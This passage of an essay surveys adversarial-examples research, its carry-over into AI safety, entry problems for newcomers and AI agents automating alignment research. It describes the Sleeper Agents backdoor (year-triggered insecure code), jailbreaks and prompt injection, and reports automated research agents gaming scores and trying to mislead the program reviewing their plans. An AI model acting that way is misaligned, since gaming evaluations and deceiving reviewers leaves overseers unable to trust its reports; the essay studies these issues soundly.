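| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 75.28% of altered images and 93.6% of ordinary ones. It therefore misclassifies 6.4 ordinary images per hundred, compared with 0.5 for the best undefended model. Some of the difference comes from weaker designs rather than the defence. When Bunzel compared each defended CIFAR-10 model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of ordinary accuracy shrank from 12.0 points to 7.6.

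Even people probably can't get a perfect score on altered images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested three people on the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that its best program got wrong. On average, they recognised about 64%. If they had also recognised all the other images, they would have scored about 90% on the whole test. GPT-4 would have scored 85% on the same assumption, though nobody had designed the images to fool it.

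The human score of 90% is a rough target, since it comes from three people and a generous assumption, but it helps in judging Carlini's complaint that the field has made very limited progress. In 2018 the best CIFAR-10 defence that Athalye and colleagues tested scored 47%. The rise to 75% closed about two thirds of the gap to the human score, and more if stronger attacks would have lowered the 2018 figure. That is substantial progress on a narrow task, but Carlini is right that it has slowed. The best program in the 2024 study already scored 73.7%, and none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison is newer than 2024.

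These scores are also only as trustworthy as the attacks that produce them, because a weak attack makes any defence look good. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers often test new attacks carelessly and offers a common procedure for ranking attacks.

### A warning to alignment researchers

In his talk to alignment researchers, Carlini introduced himself as "the ghost of Christmas yet to come". His field had a simple goal and an automatic way to find failures, but after ten years it was still stuck. He advised his listeners to pick a problem that isn't partly about adversarial examples, "because if it is, you're going to lose". He thought the subject mattered even where there are no attackers. If someone who is trying to make a system fail cannot do it, the system is unlikely to fail that way by chance, so attacks are a good way to estimate the worst case.

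By then many of his colleagues were turning from images to language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a February 2025 paper by Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argues that this made the work harder. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues), from the same month, independently reaches a similar conclusion.

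| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The wrong label | A harmful answer, though people disagree about what is harmful |
| What an attacker may do | Change each pixel by at most ε | Write anything, and sometimes retrain the model |
| How researchers looked for the worst case | By automatic calculation | Mostly by human ingenuity, as of 2025 |
| How they score the result | Compare the answer with a known label | Ask another language model to judge the answer |
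| Whether others can repeat the test | Usually, because the models are public | Often not, because companies change their models without notice |

Each row describes a change that removed something that had attracted machine learning researchers. Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that the models acting as judges are often only slightly better than random guessing. They also say that researchers lost a useful check on their tests. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so if a defence appears to survive unlimited changes, the test must be faulty. Language models offered no equivalent check, because automatic attacks often failed even when they had no limits and the model had no special defence. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but that he did not think anyone in the world could do the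 same for a language model. He acknowledged that text might be easier to defend, because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs to choose from than with an image made of a million continuous pixel values.

Rando and colleagues also give the best reply to their own argument. The problems may look harder because researchers have finally stopped working on toy problems. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for making explosives. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads it while working for someone else carries them out. Real people stand to gain from both attacks. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism that no attacker would follow the rules applies much less here, because attackers on language models have hardly any rules to follow.

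Rando and colleagues argue that a paper can usefully either demonstrate a danger in a real system, even without a precise definition of harm, or study a small, exact problem to find out why models fail. They want each paper to state which it is doing. Schwinn and colleagues also favour smaller problems, and recommend testing one kind of harm at a time on models that anyone can download. Both groups would in effect bring back the kind of problem that made adversarial examples popular, even though a decade of work on such a problem produced solutions that did not carry over. Their case is still fairly strong, because researchers who cannot tell whether they have succeeded on a small problem are unlikely to be able to tell on a large one.

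### Who stayed and what they brought with them

No survey or career study appears to follow people from adversarial examples into wider safety work. Some researchers have clearly made the move. Carlini described himself to the alignment researchers as a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room. The 2025 paper lists him and Rando as employees of Anthropic. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken the thirteen defences together in 2020, also co-wrote *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* with seven others, a 2023 conference paper that applied their old question to language models.

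These careers show that the route exists, but not how many people took it. Carlini is well known because he stayed, and it is easy to overlook researchers who published one broken defence in 2018 and then changed topics. Tracing what researchers who first appear on the running list in, say, 2018 did next could give a better estimate. For now, a core of specialists is known to have stayed, but the overall retention rate is unknown.

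There is better evidence that methods and ideas carried over to AI safety. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, applies them directly to alignment. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on a helper system to train or check it. A reward model, for instance, scores the main system's answers, and the main system learns to give answers that score well. If the helper has weaknesses like those of an image classifier, training will reward the main system for finding them. People may not notice, because the scores will be high.

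FAR.AI's researchers tested whether more capable systems also have such weaknesses, using KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games by exploiting KataGo's mistakes. Go programs learn by playing against opponents that are trying to beat them, so they ought to be unusually hard to exploit. The experiment shows that a system can be highly skilled on average and still fail badly in the worst case. FAR.AI accepts that it is weaker evidence about more general systems.

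Yet FAR.AI preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper is vulnerable, rather than call for more people to work on defences, because adversarial robustness already had plenty of researchers and had made only modest progress. It gave robustness a 20% chance of being solved before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance of never being solved. Research on adversarial examples had produced a way to test alignment plans and a reason to doubt them, but no solution that those plans could use.

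Institutions changed as well. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* describes how a niche subject acquired benchmarks, dedicated workshops and a regular place at the main conferences. Machine learning security now has its own conference, SaTML. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, includes adversarial examples in a series on key concepts in AI safety, alongside interpretability and specification. AI companies employ specialists in the subject. There is less evidence on whether funders changed what they pay for or universities changed what they teach.

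Most of these changes made machine learning researchers take security more seriously, which is only part of what AI safety's recruiters wanted. A company that hires someone to stop jailbreaks is protecting its model from its users, but the target agenda also includes protecting people from the model. The same skills help with that only to the extent that FAR.AI's argument holds. Adversarial examples did draw researchers in, and people and testing methods carried over to AI safety, but defences did not. Redirection was partial, and evidence on retention is missing. The field partly escaped absorption. Waseda's list for August 2026 includes papers on jailbreaks and AI agents, but many others on the list still compare attacks on image classifiers.

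### Foresight or luck

The recruiters deserve credit for foresight if they correctly predicted how this work would become useful. Amodei and colleagues came close in 2016, when they mentioned adversarial examples as a possible weakness of learned reward functions. FAR.AI later rated the use of such functions among the alignment methods at highest risk, for much the same reason.

But Amodei and colleagues made the point only in passing. According to FAR.AI, people in AI safety often assumed that systems would become robust on their own as they became more capable. That assumption would have made robustness an odd choice for training recruits. Goodfellow expected solutions to carry over. Instead, the skill of testing whether a defence works carried over, and researchers acquired it largely because the defences kept failing.

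The first large practical use for skill with adversarial examples was work on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which the recruiters had not planned for. *Concrete Problems* dealt with accidents, whereas these attacks are deliberate. They became urgent because companies released general-purpose language models to the public. The recruiters were right that worst-case failures would matter for advanced AI, but it was luck that a commercial product gave thousands of specialists in altered photographs a reason to work on them.

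## Later entry problems in AI safety, and AI systems that solve them

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini, who had spent years breaking defences against adversarial examples, helped write a new list of entry problems for AI safety. He and his co-authors wanted machine learning researchers to work on much more than adversarial examples. Interpretability researchers and the British government later published their own lists for other kinds of newcomers. By 2026, AI agents could solve some of the problems offered to recruits, at far lower cost than people could.

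### A roadmap for machine learning researchers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out four areas of research for academics who Hendrycks thought weren't ready for a full discussion of existential risk. *Robustness* means withstanding attacks and rare events, and *monitoring* means noticing when a model is going wrong. *Alignment* means building models that pursue human values, even when those values are hard to specify. *External safety* covers threats to the way people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

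In each area they suggested projects that someone could start within a few years. One is to improve *calibration*. A weather model is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the model gives a 70% chance of rain. Many models are overconfident, and anyone who can train a classifier can measure how overconfident they are. This work plausibly connects to the target agenda, because people in charge of a very capable system will need to know when to overrule it.

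The paper gave adversarial examples their own section. It said that simplified problems help research, but that researchers may wish to avoid "focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification". It suggested studying attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not been told about.

Work on *backdoors*, another suggested topic, has come closer to the target agenda. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger that an attacker chose. For example, a face recognition system might let anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building. Researchers worried about deceptive AI fear a similar problem, in which a model behaves well in testing and badly later. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, used a backdoor to imitate this. The team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year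 as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The method did carry over to the target agenda, though computer security researchers were studying backdoors before the roadmap appeared.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who entered the field because of the roadmap. There is some sign of institutional change. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, partly with Open Philanthropy's money, gave $10.9 million to 11 projects on safe machine learning. Universities take a science agency's grants seriously, but how much the roadmap contributed to this programme is unknown. The programme is also weak evidence of redirection because it partly depends on the recruiters' own funder.

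### Problem lists for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. In December 2022 one of them, Neel Nanda, published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which graded the problems by difficulty so that beginners could tell where to start. He also supplied software for examining models, and tiny language models with one to four layers to practise on. Students and programmers could take part without a laboratory or a supervisor.

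A typical exercise starts with an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a small language model completes with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this sentence and on a version with other names, then copies the internal values of one component from the first run into the second. If this moves the second answer towards "Mary", that component carries information about the name. Repeating this for every component gives a rough map of how the model chooses the word.

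These exercises lead fairly directly to the target agenda. If researchers could read a large model's computations as well as they can read a tiny one's, they might catch a model that behaves well only because it has detected a test. The main doubt from the beginning was whether the methods would work on large models.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, took up that doubt. Its list is for people who already do research, and much of it concerns the field's foundations, such as how to divide a network into meaningful parts and how to check that an explanation is true. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported a test of the *sparse autoencoder*, a popular tool meant to split a model's activity into separate concepts. It was worse at recognising harmful requests than a much simpler classifier that used the model's activity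 directly. The team had chosen a job that people outside the specialty might want done, and it cut back its work on the tool after seeing the result, whereas researchers on image robustness went on raising a score for years after critics had questioned its purpose.

The best evidence on later careers comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, including Nanda. About three quarters of the former fellows who answered a 2024 survey were still working on alignment. Fewer than half answered, and those who had left alignment work were probably less likely to answer, so the true rate may be well below three quarters. MATS also covers many subjects besides interpretability and selects people who already want to work on safety.

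### Alignment questions for other disciplines

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked beyond machine learning for researchers by launching a fund called the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who thought alignment research was "not happening fast enough" for the pace of AI development. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, AISI welcomes people "just beginning to explore" the subject and asks for expertise from fields whose members may never have considered alignment.

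The fund states its target agenda openly alongside the entry problem. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* reduces the agenda to two questions: how can people stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, even if the systems attempt them, and how can people design systems that do not attempt them? The institute then restates parts of these questions in terms a particular discipline already uses.

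Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, is a good example. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who could not answer the question alone. Suppose one system announces the total of a million numbers. The judge cannot add them up, so the system must split the list in half and give a subtotal for each half. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false. The opponent picks a half to dispute, the first system splits that half, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single number, and the judge can check it against the list.

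Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory to show that, in an idealised model, a judge with limited time can settle much harder questions by watching a debate than by checking a single argument. The opponent in the example knows which half to dispute because it can redo the sums. But in a long scientific argument, an honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and unable to find the faulty step. A complexity theorist who has never trained a model can ask which rules of debate would avoid this problem. An economist might start with how to reward an agent whose work the employer cannot check, which is already a familiar question in economics.

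Here, as in law and economics, a newcomer's first paper can already be a small part of the target agenda, so the newcomer doesn't have to switch problems later to contribute to it. The drawback is that a theorem about ideal debaters may not hold for real models. The fund also wants work in the opposite direction, from ideas to tests. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for measurable versions of conceptual problems, such as how well a system does on tasks that people lack the expertise or time to judge.

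In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions, so about one in thirteen succeeded. The winners work on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other subjects. Not all of them are new to AI safety, since one grant went to LawZero, an organisation founded to work on it.

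Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI also offers computing time and an alignment researcher with whom recipients can discuss ideas. The researcher may matter more than the computing time, because Hill and colleagues attributed much of the penalty for changing field to missing expertise. A complexity theorist who publishes alone on alignment could easily prove results that the field doesn't need. There is no evidence yet on how many recipients will stay in the field after their grants end.

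### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 on technical research and 500 on subjects such as policy. His estimate for 2022 was about 400, so by his estimates the field nearly tripled in three years. He listed the organisations in the field and added up estimates of the staff at each. This method largely misses professors and students who work on safety in ordinary university departments, and the total depends on which organisations he included.

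The fund received 800 applications, more than the 600 technical researchers McAleese counted. Some must have come from people in his count and others from large teams, but recruiters evidently no longer have much trouble getting outsiders to apply. Places are scarcer than applicants, since more than 700 applications failed, and people who cannot get a grant or a job cannot stay in the field, however interesting they find the problem. The supply of posts and supervisors therefore matters more for AI safety now than it did in 2017, when OpenAI's safety team had two people.

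### Agents that do the research

Yet safety researchers at AI companies still complain of a shortage of people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Kaufman recorded nearly the same premise from Amodei in 2017. Amodei's answer was to recruit, while Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again.

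They gave the agents a problem that OpenAI had once used to attract people. In December 2023 OpenAI published work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers as a guide, a stand-in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. It offered $10 million in grants for alignment research and told applicants that they needed no experience of the subject. Researchers score progress on the problem by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

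performance gap recovered = (result − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model reaches 75% with the weak model's guidance, it has recovered half the gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents, working in parallel for a combined 800 hours, recovered 97% of the gap on a set of chat data. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

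Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then tried ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

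The score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps, its score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 43%. If it closes none of the third gap, its score is zero. An agent therefore could not score well by perfecting one benchmark and neglecting the rest. This mattered because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

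For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

| Problem | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Almost none |
| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2.8 |
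| Jailbreaks | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 |

The test favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Keeping the best also inflated the agents' score, because some of those results were lucky. A researcher who could have revised an idea 150 times would surely have improved it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence about cost, since an agent's AI model fees were about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

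Two further results strengthen the main finding. For all ten problems, the leading methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

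Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them, but they still depended on human ideas. Every agent had read the published literature first, and on several problems nearly all of them settled on one approach from it and looked for the best version. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed the same earlier paper.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers have already characterised well. This limit matters for recruitment because the problems that agents solved have public benchmarks, clear scores and quick feedback, the same qualities that make a good entry problem.

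### Judging proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models judge research proposals, a part of research that has no automatic score. They used a model to write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to rate them. Pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst 41%.

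Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from chance. The proposals answered questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Part of the difficulty was that models tended to prefer the proposal that answered its question most closely, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the pairs where both proposals answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

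Every other leading model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from guessing. The test may partly explain these scores, since a model's answers can differ from those of ten researchers without being wrong.

The experts themselves agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without filtering for confidence, little better than chance. The 77% applies only to the pairs that survived the filters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that either they or the models could form a considered opinion with so little to go on. With longer study, the experts might have agreed more, and perhaps the models would have judged better.

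*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a related skill and found the opposite. Models designed a series of experiments on a fixed research problem and drew conclusions from them, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error is wide, but the model is ahead even at the low end of the range. The problems were in AI development generally, and someone else had chosen them. So models may already be better than experts at deciding which experiment to run next, though they cannot yet match experts at recognising which safety project is worth starting.

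### Whether newcomers are still needed

Entry problems may have lost most of their direct value. A company that has a benchmark for deception can buy about 37 hours of an agent's time for the price of one hour of a researcher's. In 2016 a recruiter could tell a student that progress on a small problem would be useful in itself. If a student now picks a well-measured failure in a small model, agents will probably have worked on it first.

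People would then be more useful before and after the search for methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Building the benchmarks that the Alignment Project has called for is an entry problem of this kind, though it is much harder for a beginner than training a classifier.

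Checking the agents also takes work. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and some had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which agents sometimes cheated openly, or raised a score in a way that missed the purpose of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of changes written in dense jargon, and researchers who read through them often formed a mistaken impression. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

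The other conclusion is that people should keep solving entry problems because of what they learn from them. Somebody has to choose the benchmarks and notice the mistakes, and researchers have usually acquired that judgement by working on smaller problems first. Research on adversarial examples supports this view, because people learned to test safeguards by watching defences fail. A newcomer who reads a leaderboard while agents try 150 methods may learn much less from each failure.

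Nobody has yet shown that working on tractable problems makes people better at choosing larger ones. The TASTE researchers' low initial agreement gives some reason to doubt that a few years of practice produce a shared sense of what is important. A study could test this by having newcomers judge the same pairs of proposals before and after a year of working on tractable problems, and comparing them with others who spent the year supervising agents. The case for training is still good enough to act on, since the field will need people who can judge its research and has no other known way to produce them. But an employer has little reason to spend $150 an hour on results it can get for $4, so universities, fellowships and public funds will mainly have to pay for the training.

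### Offers to mathematicians

About 70% of the early-career mathematicians whom Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed in 2026 thought their chances of an academic career had recently fallen, which gives mathematicians a new reason to consider changing field. The Alignment Project, which included mathematics in its first round, offers them grants, computing and an adviser on the same terms as other applicants. ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, runs Safeguarded AI, a programme to find mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with experts in category theory, an abstract study of mathematical structures, and in formal verification, which uses proofs to check that software does what its designers intended.

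Both funders let mathematicians begin with skills they already have, but proofs may not be the main work the funders need from them. Once someone has precisely stated a conjecture about debate, an AI model may settle it within hours. The proof will not show that real judges and debaters resemble the ones in the theorem, and a mathematician will need to learn a good deal about AI systems to find out whether they do.
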